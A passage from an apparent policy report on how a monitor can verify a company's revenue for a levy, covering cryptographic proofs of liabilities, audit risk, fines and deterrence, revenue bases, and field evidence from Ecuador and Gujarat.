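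Otherwise, privacy is a problem. In the four-customer tree, B learns exactly how much A spent, which a business buyer may not want a competitor to know. Dagher and colleagues solved this by replacing the visible amounts with commitments that hide a number but still allow addition. If *g* and *h* are fixed public values and *r* is a random number, the commitment to an amount *v* is *g*^*v* × *h*^*r*. Multiplying two commitments gives:

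(*g*^*v*₁ × *h*^*r*₁) × (*g*^*v*₂ × *h*^*r*₂) = *g*^(*v*₁ + *v*₂) × *h*^(*r*₁ + *r*₂)

The result is a commitment to the sum of the two amounts. The seller can reveal the total of all sales to the monitor without revealing any individual sale. Dagher and colleagues found this practical even for an exchange with millions of customers, since a single machine could produce the proof in a few hours.

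Hiding the amounts would also hide negative entries, so the seller has to attach a range proof to each commitment. The proof shows that the hidden number lies between zero and a fixed maximum without revealing it. The maximum is necessary because the arithmetic wraps around, like an odometer that returns to zero after 999,999. On that odometer, adding 600,000 has the same effect as subtracting 400,000. A seller could similarly use an enormous positive entry to lower the total. Chalkias and colleagues recommend a maximum low enough that the sums can't wrap around.

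*LPOR* (2026) proposes a simpler alternative in which an exchange publishes every entry, with a code in place of the customer's name and no negative amounts. Anyone can then add up the list. But if a company sells to a few large buyers, competitors might recognise those buyers from the amounts alone.

Customers also need to check their proofs against the same published total. Otherwise the seller could show A and B one tree with a total of $400,000 and show C and D another with a total of $600,000. Every customer would find its purchase, while the seller reported only $400,000 to the monitor. Chalkias and colleagues recommend publishing a single root where everyone can see it and nobody can change it, such as on a blockchain. Each entry should also include something unique, such as the unit's serial number, because the seller could otherwise count one sale and show the same entry to two customers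 who each bought a unit for $100,000.

### How many customers need to check

Suppose the seller omits *t* customers without knowing which customers will check, and each customer checks independently with probability *c*. The probability that at least one of the omitted customers notices has the same form as the one for tracing dispatch notes:

1 − (1 − *c*)^*t*

If the company in the example hides 500 sales to 500 different customers, and each customer has a 1% chance of checking, the probability that at least one checks is 1 − 0.99^500, or about 99%. Chalkias and colleagues prove a corresponding limit on a cheating company's chance of going undetected. Few customers need to check, because each one the company omits adds a small risk of detection.

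Like tracing a sample, the method is good at detecting widespread omissions, but it would catch a single omission only 1% of the time.

The 99% chance of detection also depends on the seller being unable to predict who will check. Suppose the same 1% of customers check every year and the rest never do. Once the seller knows who checks, it can hide all 500 sales among the other customers without any risk from these checks. The people who complained in São Paulo did so more than eight times each on average, so checking may well be concentrated among a few customers. Chalkias and colleagues warn that customers who request proofs from the company reveal that they are checking. They suggest ways for customers to download proofs without showing which ones they want, and independent software that could check automatically. Automatic checking would lead more customers to check and leave the seller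 fewer safe targets.

Collusion also lowers the probability of detection. If the company gives discounts to 450 of the 500 omitted buyers in return for their silence, only 50 might complain, and the probability falls to about 40%. If all 500 accept, it falls to zero. *Mitigating Collusions in Proofs of Liabilities* (2026) argues that existing schemes, including those already in use, fail when a provider colludes with a customer. It proposes a design that detects cheating without customers' cooperation. For hidden sales, the monitor would still need some trace of the transaction that the buyer and seller don't control.

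The number of buyers matters more than the number of sales. If five customers bought the 500 hidden units, and each had a 1% chance of checking, the chance of detection would be only about 5%. If the monitor knows who the large buyers are, it should ask them to check instead of waiting for them to.

Even honest customers may not know that they should check. If a sister company issued the invoice, the buyer may not realise that its purchase belongs in the reporting party's total. The monitor should therefore publicise the name of every company and product that the report covers. Customers also need their own record of how much they bought, which they may not have for paid access to AI models.

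Finally, a customer who finds an omission has to persuade the monitor that the sale took place. A proof of inclusion can't help, because the seller never created one for the missing sale. The seller can deny that the sale happened, and a customer with a grudge can invent a sale. Chalkias and colleagues acknowledge that none of the schemes they reviewed can settle such a dispute. They suggest that both parties sign each transaction and that the company send the signed record to the customer's email or phone, so that the company can't destroy the evidence by removing it from its website. *SoK Auditability and Accountability in Distributed Payment Systems*, a review of payment systems that regulators can audit, also notes that research lacks a way to resolve disputes between regulators and audited companies.

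In São Paulo, a shopper could first complain without proof, and the shop had ten days to respond. To make an official complaint that could lead to a fine, the shopper had to submit the receipt or another proof of purchase. If the shop had refused to give a receipt, the shopper might have only a card statement.

The monitor should therefore base the calculation on the share of customers who will check, complain and provide evidence. If only one in five of the customers who check would also complain and provide evidence, the 1% becomes 0.2%, and the probability of at least one usable complaint about the 500 hidden sales is 1 − 0.998^500, or about 63%.

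## How much assurance the tests give together

A monitor would not rely solely on a 63% chance of a customer complaint, but it can combine complaints with dispatch notes, bank records and a stock count. Together, these tests should miss fewer omissions than any one of them alone. The improvement is smaller if the party can defeat several tests with the same act of concealment.

### The audit risk model

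Auditors combine their evidence using the audit risk model. Audit risk is the chance that an auditor gives a clean opinion on accounts containing a material error, meaning one large enough to matter to readers. Under the PCAOB's *AS 1101*, it depends on three other risks. Inherent risk is the chance of such an error before considering the company's controls. Control risk is the chance that the controls fail to prevent or catch it, and detection risk is the chance that the auditor's own tests miss it. In its simplest form, the model multiplies them:

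audit risk = inherent risk × control risk × detection risk

The auditor chooses an acceptable audit risk and works out from it how reliable the tests must be. Suppose the acceptable audit risk is 5% and the auditor sets inherent risk at 1, the maximum. If the auditor trusts the controls enough to set control risk at 0.3, the detection risk, which is the chance that the tests miss an omission, can be as high as about 17% (0.05 ÷ 0.3). A monitor that distrusts the controls sets control risk at 1, so its detection risk can be no higher than 5%.

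Under this model, distrusting the party adds little work. If 5% of dispatched sales are missing from the ledger, the auditor needs to trace about 35 dispatch notes and the monitor about 59. But the PCAOB's appendix on the model assumes that nonsampling risk is negligible, and for a monitor this is often the largest risk. Suppose there is a 30% chance that the party has destroyed the notes for all its hidden sales. The monitor's detection risk is then 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.05, or about 34%, and it would still be 30% if the monitor traced every remaining note.

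The percentages illustrate a judgement; nobody has observed the company's controls failing three times in ten. If the true control risk were 0.5 rather than 0.3, an auditor who planned for an audit risk of 5% would be running one of more than 8%. The PCAOB describes the model as "not intended to be a mathematical formula" that covers every factor, though some auditors find it useful for planning. *Summary of Conforming Amendments SSA 315 (Revised 2021)*, from Singapore's accountancy institute, ISCA, says that auditors may express risk in percentages or in words, and that making an appropriate assessment matters more than which they choose.

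Readers also have to consider how likely the party was to cheat in the first place, because an audit risk of 5% doesn't mean they can be 95% sure of a clean finding. If 900 of 1,000 companies hide sales, and a monitor misses 5% of those companies and never accuses an honest one, it wrongly clears 45 companies. That is 4.5% of the total, so the monitor has met its target. But it also clears the 100 honest companies, so 45 of its 145 clean findings, or 31%, are wrong. If only 100 of the companies hid sales, about 0.6% of the clean findings would be wrong.

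### Why independence between tests matters

Suppose a monitor has three tests, and each misses an omission 40% of the time. If the tests are independent, meaning that a miss by one doesn't make the others more likely to miss, all three miss it 6.4% of the time (0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4). But if a single act of concealment causes every miss, all three miss it 40% of the time.

Most cases will be somewhere in between. Suppose there is a 25% chance that the party has edited the database from which all three tests draw their data, in which case all three miss the omission. Otherwise, each test independently misses it 20% of the time. Each test still has a 40% miss rate overall, but the chance that all three miss the omission is about 26%, four times what it would be if the tests were independent. A fourth test from the same database would only reduce it to about 25%. A test with the same 40% miss rate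 that used an unrelated source would reduce it to about 10%.

Tests used together can detect more hidden revenue than they would if they were independent, when each tends to catch what the others miss. For example, customs records can reveal hidden exports but not hidden domestic sales, while a list of domestic deliveries can reveal hidden domestic sales but not hidden exports.

The PCAOB's appendix partly allows for related tests. It defines each later risk as the chance that a test misses an error given that the earlier checks missed it. Multiplying these risks is correct even if the tests are related. But the appendix also calls the risks "independent", and an auditor could easily use each test's overall miss rate instead. In the database example, the third test misses 40% of all omissions but about 91% of those that the first two missed.

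### Asking who would have to falsify what

Nobody is likely to know these probabilities for a real company. The monitor can still check whether its tests are independent by asking, for each kind of omission, who would have to falsify or withhold what. The answers for the company in the example might look like this:

| How the company hides revenue | What someone must falsify or withhold | Who must take part | Where it may still show |
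|---|---|---|---|
| Ships units without invoicing them, to buyers who know nothing about it | Dispatch notes, stock figures, bank accounts | Company staff | Buyers' purchase records; supplier's deliveries compared with a stock count |
| Does the same with buyers who share the gain | The same records, plus the buyers' answers | Company staff and buyers | Supplier's deliveries compared with a stock count |
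| Buys and sells units off the books | Purchase records as well | Company staff, buyers and perhaps a second supplier | Import records; second supplier's customer list |
| Has buyers pay part of the price to an affiliate | The contract price and the reason for the second payment | Company, affiliate and buyers | Affiliate's bank statements |
| Labels units as a product outside the levy | Product names on invoices and in the ledger | Company staff | Serial numbers; buyers' descriptions of what they bought |

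Suppose the monitor traces dispatch notes, checks the commission file and matches warranty registrations, and all three sets of records are on the company's server. One administrator could delete an uninvoiced sale from all of them, so the three checks count as only one test for that kind of omission. The monitor would get more assurance by keeping the dispatch test and replacing the other two with a check of buyers' tax claims and a comparison of the supplier's delivery figures with the monitor's own stock count. To hide a sale, the company would then need help from outsiders or a second source of goods.

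The monitor should also look for information that all its tests rely on. If the company supplied the list of businesses in its group and left one out, the monitor will not ask the bank, the buyers or the supplier about that business. They could then all answer truthfully without revealing that business's sales.

Surprise can make it harder for the party to defeat several tests at once. Under the PCAOB's *AS 2301*, auditors should make their work somewhat unpredictable each year, for example by arriving unannounced, changing the timing of tests or checking items they would usually consider too small to test. A party can prepare false records for the tests it expects, but preparing for every test the monitor might choose takes more work and more accomplices.

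### When tests cannot make up for unreliable controls

In some businesses, a monitor has little to compare. Suppose the company sold software downloads instead of physical units. Its system would take the order, deliver the file, charge the customer and write the ledger entry without anyone handling a document. A programmer who made the system omit every twentieth sale from its records could hide those sales from every internal test at once.

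Auditors distinguish tests of controls from substantive tests, which look for errors in the figures. The PCAOB warns that auditors may be unable to design sufficient substantive tests when much of the information exists only in electronic form. The quality of the evidence then usually depends on controls over its accuracy and completeness, so auditors have to test those controls. The FRC, the UK audit regulator, also requires auditors to test controls when substantive tests alone cannot provide enough evidence.

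If the controls don't work, the PCAOB tells auditors either to test other controls that address the same risk or to raise their assessment of control risk and change their substantive tests. But more substantive tests won't help if such tests alone can't provide enough evidence. The IAASB's *ISA 705 (Revised)* gives this combination of ineffective controls and insufficient substantive tests as an example of an auditor being unable to obtain enough evidence.

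A monitor that refuses to rely on controls is in this position from the start whenever sales are highly automated. It shouldn't give up immediately, though, because an outside record may exist. If every customer pays by card, for example, the card processor's total is a record of sales that doesn't depend on the company's software. The monitor then has to establish that customers had no other way to pay and that it knows about every merchant account.

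Several years of clean tests do not justify trusting the controls, because a company that conceals its sales well will produce the same clean results as an honest one. According to the PCAOB, auditors cannot infer that a control works from substantive tests that found no errors, and must test the control directly.

The AUASB's *IAASB Proposed International Standards on Audit Evidence & Risk Response* (2026) summarises the IAASB's proposed changes to its rules. Auditors would have to evaluate the reliability of information, rather than only consider it, and support that evaluation by testing controls over the information or by other procedures. They could sometimes rely on tests of controls alone, but not for significant risks. They could therefore rarely do so for revenue, because they must treat its presumed fraud risk as significant.

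These changes are unlikely to cover any accounting period that begins before 2029. The consultation was due to close on 15 December 2026, according to the IAASB's *Strengthening the Risk-Based Audit Framework*. The IAASB's *Summary Work Plan for 2024-2027* (2026) gives the last quarter of 2027 as the target for final standards, and the board proposes that they take effect about 18 months later.

### Choosing between a qualified opinion and a disclaimer

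An auditor who can't get enough evidence can qualify the opinion or disclaim it. Under the IAASB's rules, if the possible errors could be material but not "pervasive", the auditor qualifies the opinion, accepting the accounts except for the possible effects of a stated problem. If the errors could be both material and pervasive, the auditor disclaims the opinion, which means giving none. An error that affects only one item can still be pervasive if it could represent a substantial proportion of the accounts.

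When a report consists of a single revenue figure, almost any large omission could meet that definition. To justify a qualified opinion, the monitor needs an upper limit on the missing amount. Suppose the only sales it can't check are from one outlet, which received no more than 100 units during the year. At $100,000 each, those units are worth at most $10 million, or 1% of the company's true revenue, and a qualification is probably enough. If the company could easily have bought any number of units from an unknown supplier, the monitor has no such limit and should disclaim. A merely theoretical possibility of such purchases shouldn't be enough for a disclaimer, or no auditor could ever give a clean opinion. The choice still leaves room for judgement. KPMG gave a qualified opinion on Iraq's oil fund even though nobody could estimate how much oil smugglers had taken.

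The party may also create the problem, for example by stopping the monitor from counting stock or writing to customers. The IAASB requires an auditor to ask managers to lift such a restriction and, if they refuse, to raise it with the company's governing body and look for other evidence. If that fails and the possible errors are pervasive, the auditor should withdraw where possible and otherwise decline to give an opinion. Under the PCAOB's *AS 3105*, auditors should ordinarily decline to give an opinion when the client imposes restrictions that significantly limit their work. A monitor appointed by law may have no right to withdraw, but it can still decline to give an opinion.

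If the monitor has found the 500 missing sales, it has evidence that the report is wrong and should state that $50 million is missing rather than issue a disclaimer. An auditor would qualify the opinion or, if the error was pervasive, give an adverse opinion, meaning that the accounts are not fairly presented.

### What different kinds of assurance let a reader conclude

A full audit provides *reasonable assurance*, which is high but not absolute. The PCAOB requires auditors to reduce audit risk to "an appropriately low level", but its definition gives no percentage. The auditor gives a positive opinion that the figures are right in all material respects. If a monitor gave such an opinion on the company's $950 million, readers could reasonably treat the figure as complete, apart from omissions too small to matter.

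With *limited assurance*, the practitioner does less work, often mainly questioning managers and comparing figures to find unusual patterns. The practitioner then gives a negative conclusion, stating only that nothing came to their attention to suggest that the figures are materially wrong. This is weak protection against deliberate omission, because the managers who hid the sales will be the ones answering the questions, and they can keep the profit margin looking normal by leaving out the matching costs too.

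In an *agreed-upon procedures* engagement, the practitioner carries out steps agreed in advance and reports the results without drawing a conclusion. For example, the practitioner might report tracing 300 randomly chosen dispatch notes to the ledger and finding an entry for each. Readers have to work out for themselves that this result limits missing sales to about 1%, and only among sales that still have notes. The report is only as useful as the steps, so the party whose revenue is in question should not choose them.

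A monitor can rarely give reasonable assurance that a party it distrusts has reported all its revenue. It may be able to give it for a narrower claim, such as that the report includes every unit that a particular supplier delivered and the party sold. For everything else, it is usually more honest to describe the tests, their results, as in an agreed-upon procedures report, and what the tests could not reveal.

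### Writing the finding

Suppose the company in the example bought 500 units from a second supplier and sold them to cooperative buyers, who paid into a foreign account. It kept the purchases and the sales out of its books. The monitor doesn't know about any of this, and all its tests agree with the 9,500 reported sales. It could write:

> We examined the company's sales for the year and found no unreported revenue. We therefore confirm that the company reported all its revenue, which was $950 million.

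The first sentence is true, but the second doesn't follow from it and is wrong by $50 million. A better finding would be:

> We express no conclusion on whether the company reported all its revenue. It reported 9,500 sales worth $950 million. We compared these with the company's dispatch notes, delivery figures that its main supplier sent us, our own stock counts at the start and end of the year, and statements that banks sent us for six accounts. We found no unreported sales. The stock comparison had about a 95% chance of revealing a shortfall of 330 or more of the main supplier's units, and the bank statements could have revealed unreported receipts in the six accounts. Our tests could not reveal extra payments to affiliates, or sales of other suppliers' units if buyers paid into other accounts. We cannot estimate how much revenue these might involve.

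The figure of 330 units assumes that the stock balance has a standard error of 100 units and that the monitor investigates any shortfall above about 165. If the company had hidden 165 of the main supplier's units, worth $16.5 million, the stock comparison would have had about an even chance of detecting it.

An auditor who disclaims an opinion under US rules could not write the finding this way. The PCAOB tells auditors not to list the procedures they performed and bars them from giving opinions on individual items, because either may overshadow the disclaimer. The concern is sensible, since a reader may remember four reassuring tests and forget that the monitor reached no conclusion. But whoever collects the levy needs the list to decide what to check next. The monitor can reduce the risk by saying in the first sentence that it reached no conclusion, as it does here.

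If the monitor can justify a qualified opinion instead, it should follow the PCAOB's rules on wording. Auditors must use a phrase such as "except for", because the board considers "subject to" neither clear nor forceful enough. The exception must also concern the possible error, not the restriction on the auditor's work. The monitor should therefore write "except for any unreported sales from the outlet" rather than "except for the limits on our access", which doesn't identify what may be missing from the total.

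A detailed finding shows the company where the monitor didn't look, so the monitor can give the full version to whoever relies on the figure and publish a shorter one that keeps the opening sentence. It should also change some of its tests the following year, since the company may still see the full version if the two sides go to court.

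## Penalties, audit rights and the choice of what to charge on

If a company caught hiding $50 million in sales only has to pay the $7.5 million it owed all along, it loses nothing by trying. The penalty therefore affects how much revenue goes unreported. So do the monitor's legal rights and the choice of revenue base, since some bases are much easier to check than others.

### When hiding sales pays

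Suppose the company cares only about money. An honest report costs it the full $7.5 million. If it hides the sales, there is a chance *p* that it has to pay the $7.5 million after all, plus a fine of *F* million dollars. Hiding the sales pays, on average, unless:

*p* × (7.5 + *F*) ≥ 7.5

This is the same as *F* ≥ 7.5 × (1 − *p*) / *p*. At a 20% chance of detection, the fine must be at least $30 million, or four times the amount withheld. At 50%, a fine of $7.5 million is enough, but at 5% it has to be $142.5 million. The company should also owe interest on the $7.5 million it withheld. If the state takes three years to recover that money and charges no interest, the company has had a free loan, which at 8% a year saves it nearly $2 million.

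Detection doesn't deter the company if the state then fails to collect. Carrillo, Pomeranz and Singhal therefore define *p* in *Dodging the Taxman* (2017) as the chance that the authority both catches and punishes a firm. If a monitor detects 80% of omissions but the state collects in only 15% of those cases, *p* is 12% and the fine has to be $55 million.

The formula also treats *p* as fixed, although it normally rises with the number of hidden sales. Suppose the monitor traces 60 dispatch notes, every hidden sale left a note, and finding one missing entry leads the monitor to the rest. The fine is four times the levy withheld. If the company hides 500 sales, the chance of detection is about 95%, and it loses heavily on average. If it hides 18, the chance is about 10%, and it gains about $130,000 on average. Hiding sales stops being profitable at about 37, so the fine discourages large omissions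 but not small ones.

A fine based on the unpaid levy does not work for a legal threshold, because hiding one sale can keep the company below the threshold and free it from an entire legal duty. If the duty would cost $20 million a year and the monitor has only a 3% chance of finding the hidden sale, as with a sample of 300 dispatches, the fine would have to be about $647 million to deter the company, which a court is unlikely to impose for one missing invoice.

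### Limits on fines and what the formula leaves out

English and American courts refuse to enforce contract penalties that are far out of proportion to the interest they protect, and the US Constitution bars the government from imposing excessive fines. If the highest fine a court will accept is twice the amount withheld, or $15 million, the monitor needs at least a one in three chance of detecting the concealment. The company must also be able to pay. A subsidiary with $10 million in assets has little reason to fear a bill of $37.5 million, so the contract should require a deposit or a guarantee from the parent company. High fines should apply only to concealment, so that a company that openly disputes whether freight counts as revenue doesn't risk the same penalty as one that hides a warehouse.

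The company acts on its own estimate of *p*, which may be far from the true figure. Excellent bank data won't deter a company that doesn't know the monitor has it. A company may also overestimate a weak monitor until a few years pass without a finding.

Real taxpayers are more honest than the formula predicts. The US tax agency audits fewer than 1% of individual returns, and its civil penalty for fraud is 75% of the unpaid tax. With *p* at 1%, someone who evades a dollar of tax can expect to pay less than two cents in back tax and penalties, yet Americans pay most of what they owe. One reason is that third-party reporting makes the chance of detection much higher than the audit rate. The formula also omits taxpayers' sense of duty and the value of a good reputation.

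It also treats the company as one person. A finance director who could go to prison may gain little from saving shareholders $7.5 million, and a clerk who knows about the scheme may report it. But a sales manager whose bonus depends on this year's profit may hide sales even when the company can expect to lose from it. Personal penalties for whoever signs the report address that problem better than a larger company fine does.

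### A fixed payment with audits only on default

If checking revenue is expensive, the state may do better to charge an amount that doesn't depend on revenue. Economists call the underlying problem costly state verification. In *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification*, Townsend (1979) considers two people who agree on a contract before either knows how much one of them will earn. Only the earner learns the result, unless they pay for a check that reveals it exactly to the other person. The contract specifies which results require a check and how much the earner pays the other person.

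The payment must be the same for every result that the contract leaves unchecked. If it varied, the earner would always claim the unchecked result with the lowest payment. The earner will ask for a check only if the payment plus the cost of the check is less than that fixed amount. Townsend proves that, under his assumptions, the best contract requires checks only for results below some cutoff. This resembles a bond, where the borrower pays a fixed sum and lenders examine the accounts only on default.

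Suppose the company's sales are equally likely to be $1,200 million, $1,000 million or $500 million, and a thorough audit costs the state $6 million. A 15% share of sales brings in $180 million, $150 million or $75 million, an average of $135 million, or $129 million if the state audits every year. The state could instead charge a fixed $165 million and audit only when the company claims sales below $600 million. If the audit confirms the claim, the company pays 15% of its sales; otherwise it pays the full $165 million and a fine. An honest company still pays $135 million on average, but the state audits only one year in three on average and keeps an average of $133 million after audit costs.

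The fixed payment also makes small omissions pointless in normal years. With sales of $1,000 million, the company gains nothing by hiding 500 units. It would have to hide more than 4,000 without an audit finding them. In a bad year the payment depends on revenue again, so the usual incentive to hide individual sales comes back.

In exchange, the state gives up its share of unexpected growth. If sales reached $3,000 million, a 15% levy would bring in $450 million, but the fixed payment would still be $165 million. The state also needs a reasonable forecast to set the amount, and it learns nothing about sales in the years without audits. A fixed payment therefore doesn't help a monitor who must check a cap or a legal threshold.

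Townsend assumes that both sides know the odds of each outcome, that the earner dislikes risk, and that audits are never random. In the version with a fixed cost per audit, the other side is neutral to risk. He also assumes that both sides keep to the agreed plan, although a state that expects honest reports would be tempted to skip the expensive audit. In later models without binding commitment, honesty is harder to secure, though debt-like contracts can still be best.

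The most important assumption for a monitor is that checks are always accurate. A real audit on default has to find omitted sales in the records of a company that has just claimed few sales. If the company can hide 40% of its sales from that audit, it saves at least $75 million.

Townsend relaxed his own rule that checks must always happen. In his example with two possible results, a liar who expects a check every time has far more to lose than to gain. The other side can therefore save money by checking claims of a low result somewhat less often, without making lies worthwhile. In theory, checks could be extremely rare if the punishment were severe enough, but limits on fines prevent this in practice. Townsend acknowledges that this finding weakens the case for simple debt contracts.

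### Comparing revenue bases

The choice of base determines which omissions can reduce the payment. The last two rows of the table list ways of collecting a levy rather than bases, but these methods change what the monitor has to verify as much as a new base would.

| Basis or method | What the monitor has to check | How the party could still pay less | What the state gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gross revenue | Every sale and its full price | Hide sales, understate prices or use affiliates | Any allowance for costs, so a party can owe the levy while making a loss |
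| Profit | Every sale, price and cost | Do the same, or inflate costs | Income in years when the party makes no profit |
| Units | How many units left the business | Hide units or put more into each one | Any share in higher prices |
| Fixed fee | Whether the party paid, and its accounts if it claims it can't | Falsely claim a bad year | Extra income in good years and a measure of sales |
| Bank deducts a share of each payment | Whether all buyers pay through that bank | Take payment elsewhere or in goods | Simple treatment of refunds and loans |
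| Customs collects at the border | Quantities, descriptions and declared values | Smuggle, misdescribe or undervalue goods | Revenue from domestic sales and most services |

A charge of $15,000 per unit raises $150 million from the company's 10,000 sales, the same as the 15% levy. Under it, a false price, a freight deduction or a consulting fee paid to an affiliate no longer affects the amount due, and the monitor can rely mainly on supplier deliveries and stock counts. But the state receives nothing extra if the price doubles. The company may also sell one large unit in place of two small ones, so the contract has to define a unit by something the company can't easily combine, such as a component or a measure of capacity.

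A monitor can depend less on the company's report if a bank or customs office collects the charge, although a bank can't deduct anything from barter deals like Iraq's. Customs officials can hold goods at the border until someone pays, which helps a government that moves from a revenue share to a tariff, as the United States did with AI chips. If the tariff depends on the goods' value, customs still has to check the price.

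Outside records are less useful for verifying profit than revenue, although charging on profit looks fairer to companies with high costs. If banks and customers report that a company received $1,000 million, it can't plausibly claim less. If suppliers report that it spent $700 million and it claims $800 million, the extra $100 million may still be real, because outside reports rarely cover every cost. Carrillo and colleagues point out that the authority can't tell false costs from real ones in this situation without a full audit.

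### What Ecuadorian firms did when told of missing revenue

Ecuador's tax authority compared companies' income tax returns for 2008 to 2010 with their customers' purchase reports, card sales, customs data and bank records. In 2011 and 2012, it emailed almost 8,000 notices to firms that had reported less revenue than these sources showed, asking them to amend their returns.

Carrillo and colleagues found that only 11% to 19% of the firms emailed filed an amendment, depending on the year of the return. Some never received the email, and the authority had little power to punish those that ignored it. Under Ecuadorian law it could prosecute a firm for failing to amend only if it had delivered the notice by hand, which it considered too expensive.

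The notices for 2009 and 2010 stated how much revenue the authority had found. Firms that raised their reported revenue added 93 cents for each dollar of the discrepancy, and over a third of the firms that amended matched the authority's figure exactly. The 2008 notice gave no figure, and firms added only 36 cents per dollar, apparently because they underestimated how much the authority knew.

A monitor that shows a company evidence of 100 missing sales should therefore expect it to admit to only 100, even if it hid 500. The monitor does better to ask for a full disclosure before revealing its evidence. The difference between the company's answers before and after it sees the evidence helps show how honest it is.

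The extra revenue produced hardly any tax, because firms also raised their reported costs by 96 cents for each dollar of revenue they added. Taxable profit rose by about 4 cents per dollar of the discrepancy. Firms most often adjusted "Other Administrative Costs", which are hard to verify. If the company in the example were notified of its $50 million and reacted the same way, a 15% levy on revenue would bring in almost $7 million more, while a 15% levy on profit would bring in less than $300,000 more.

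Some of the added costs may have been real. Firms that hide sales may also leave out real costs, since a tiny profit on enormous revenue attracts auditors and a smaller business looks less suspicious. About 5% of returns from firms that owed tax reported lower costs than outsiders had reported for them. Honest mistakes are a less convincing explanation for the whole pattern, because 28% of the notified firms had originally reported no revenue.

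Carrillo and colleagues compared each firm's return before and after the notice, without a randomly chosen control group. Firms that received no notice almost never amended their returns, which is good evidence that the notices caused the amendments. However, the cost figures describe only the minority of firms that responded, and a stronger authority might have affected the rest differently.

### Terms to put in the contract

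The definition of revenue should cover combined sales. If the company sells a $100,000 unit with $20,000 of technical support, it can charge $60,000 for each and reduce its levy by $6,000 while the customer pays the same total. The contract can prevent this by counting the whole package as revenue, or by dividing the total in proportion to the parts' separate prices.

Sales to affiliates need a similar rule. If the company sells to an affiliate for $70,000 and the affiliate resells for $100,000, the levy should apply to the price that the first unrelated buyer pays. The contract must also give the monitor access to the affiliate's books, because the resale price appears only there.

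The company and its affiliates should keep their records until after the state's deadline for making a claim. Companies that produce oil and gas on US federal land, for example, have to keep royalty records for seven years. The duty to keep records should cover stock records, system logs and deleted entries as well as invoices. Consents to contact banks and customers should cover accounts opened and customers gained after the signing date, and the company and its affiliates should have to notify the monitor of new accounts within a few days.

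Many private audit clauses require several weeks' notice, which is enough time to move stock or alter files. A reasonable compromise is to require notice before examining office records but not before counting warehouse stock. Public rules can give auditors broader powers. India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) authorizes environmental auditors to enter premises, take samples and see relevant documents when a government body has assigned the audit.

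Licensing contracts often make the licensee pay for an audit that finds a shortfall above some threshold, commonly 5%. The contract should state whether the shortfall is measured against the amount owed or the amount paid. The company's shortfall of $7.5 million is exactly 5% of the $150 million it owed, so it does not exceed the threshold. But it is 5.3% of the $142.5 million the company paid, and on that measure the company has to pay for the audit.

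The contract should also state whether the monitor can charge the levy on an estimate of unreported sales. If the monitor traces 300 dispatches and finds 15 with no ledger entry, the levy on those 15 sales is $225,000, while the levy projected for all 10,000 dispatches is $7.5 million. Without such a clause, the company will offer to pay the smaller amount. A fair clause applies the projected amount unless the company produces records that disprove it.

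The penalty for refusing an audit has to be at least as large as the penalty for the worst finding. If a company would owe $37.5 million if caught underreporting but only $10 million for refusing the audit, a guilty company will refuse. The contract could require the company to pay as if it had sold every unit its suppliers delivered, at the highest recorded price, until it allows the audit. The state can also suspend the company's licence.

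Even severe penalties must be enforced to work. In the Indian state of Gujarat, a plant that fails to submit a required pollution audit risks closure and the loss of its water and electricity. Yet roughly three in ten plants submitted no report in each year of a two-year study, *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013). Some had closed or disputed that the rule covered them, but others took the risk.

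### Royalty audits on US public land

The US government has strong audit rights over oil and gas from federal land and waters, but it has had trouble using them. Producers report their own volumes and prices and pay a royalty on the value. In 2008 the GAO found that the Interior Department relied too heavily on these reports. The department had increasingly replaced full audits with narrower compliance reviews, which used outside records less consistently.

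In 2010 the GAO concluded that the department's checks on production could not give reasonable assurance that companies were measuring volumes accurately. The department had not consistently met its own inspection targets. In 2011 the GAO added federal oil and gas management to its list of high-risk government programmes. These reports criticised the government's controls, but they don't show that producers deliberately hid the oil and gas that the government failed to measure.

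Interior had also tried a royalty-in-kind programme, in which it took a share of the oil and gas and sold it. It no longer had to argue with producers about their sale prices, but it still had to know how much they had produced. In 2009 the GAO found that the department lacked reasonable assurance that it was receiving its full share of gas, and the department announced the end of the programme that year.

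### Who chooses, pays and rechecks the monitor

A monitor with every legal right may still write a false report if the party it checks can replace it. In Gujarat, polluting plants chose their own auditors and paid them about 24,000 rupees on average. Proper measurements at a typical textile plant cost around 40,000, so some auditors evidently didn't take them all.

Duflo and colleagues tested a different arrangement with the state's pollution regulator in 2009 and 2010. They randomly selected about half of 473 plants, assigned auditors to them at random, and paid the auditors a fixed 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Independent engineers repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, the auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the engineers', ranging from 35,000 rupees for the least accurate quarter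 to 52,500 for the most accurate half.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for airborne particles, but the engineers found that 59% did. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. The new system reduced these false reports by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement was not just due to better firms choosing to take part.

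Plants under the new system also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average. The reductions came mostly from the worst polluters, which faced the harshest penalties, and the share of readings within the limits barely changed. This fits the deterrence condition, because a truthful report matters to a plant only if it leads to a penalty.

The experiment tested the changes as a package, so it can't show how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when accuracy pay began in the second year, which suggests that the bonus had its own effect, but the researchers did not assign it at random. They argue that the parts depend on each other. A plant could still bribe a randomly chosen auditor if nobody repeated the readings, and an auditor who needs the plant's business next year has reason to be lenient even if someone repeats them.

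Gujarat's regulator changed its rules in 2015. The new guidelines require random assignment of auditors and checks on their work, according to *Gujarat adopts reforms after impact study shows they reduce pollution*, an announcement by J-PAL, the research network whose members wrote the study. *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India*, by 3ie, which helped fund the study, says the regulator also followed the advice to pay auditors a predetermined fee. India's national rules of August 2025 also require random assignment, but the Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change left fees to later guidelines. Another clause in the national rules still refers to audits that a project's owner assigns, so it is unclear how far owners can choose their own auditors.

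Revenue monitors need the same independence. The state should choose the monitor and pay a fee that covers the work, even if a charge on the company funds it. Rechecking revenue is harder than rechecking emissions, because an engineer can take a new sample from a chimney, but a second monitor given the same edited files will miss the same sales. The second monitor should repeat the stock count or contact buyers again, and get its own data from suppliers and banks.

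The state could also make test purchases by buying units through ordinary firms and looking for those sales in the company's report. Duflo and colleagues cite a similar theoretical proposal to check a monitor by secretly changing something and seeing whether the monitor reports it. If the company hid 5% of its sales at random, 20 test purchases would have a 64% chance of including at least one hidden sale, and the state would then know whether the monitor had found it. The state would learn nothing from these purchases if the company hid only sales to buyers it had known for years.

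## AI chip sales

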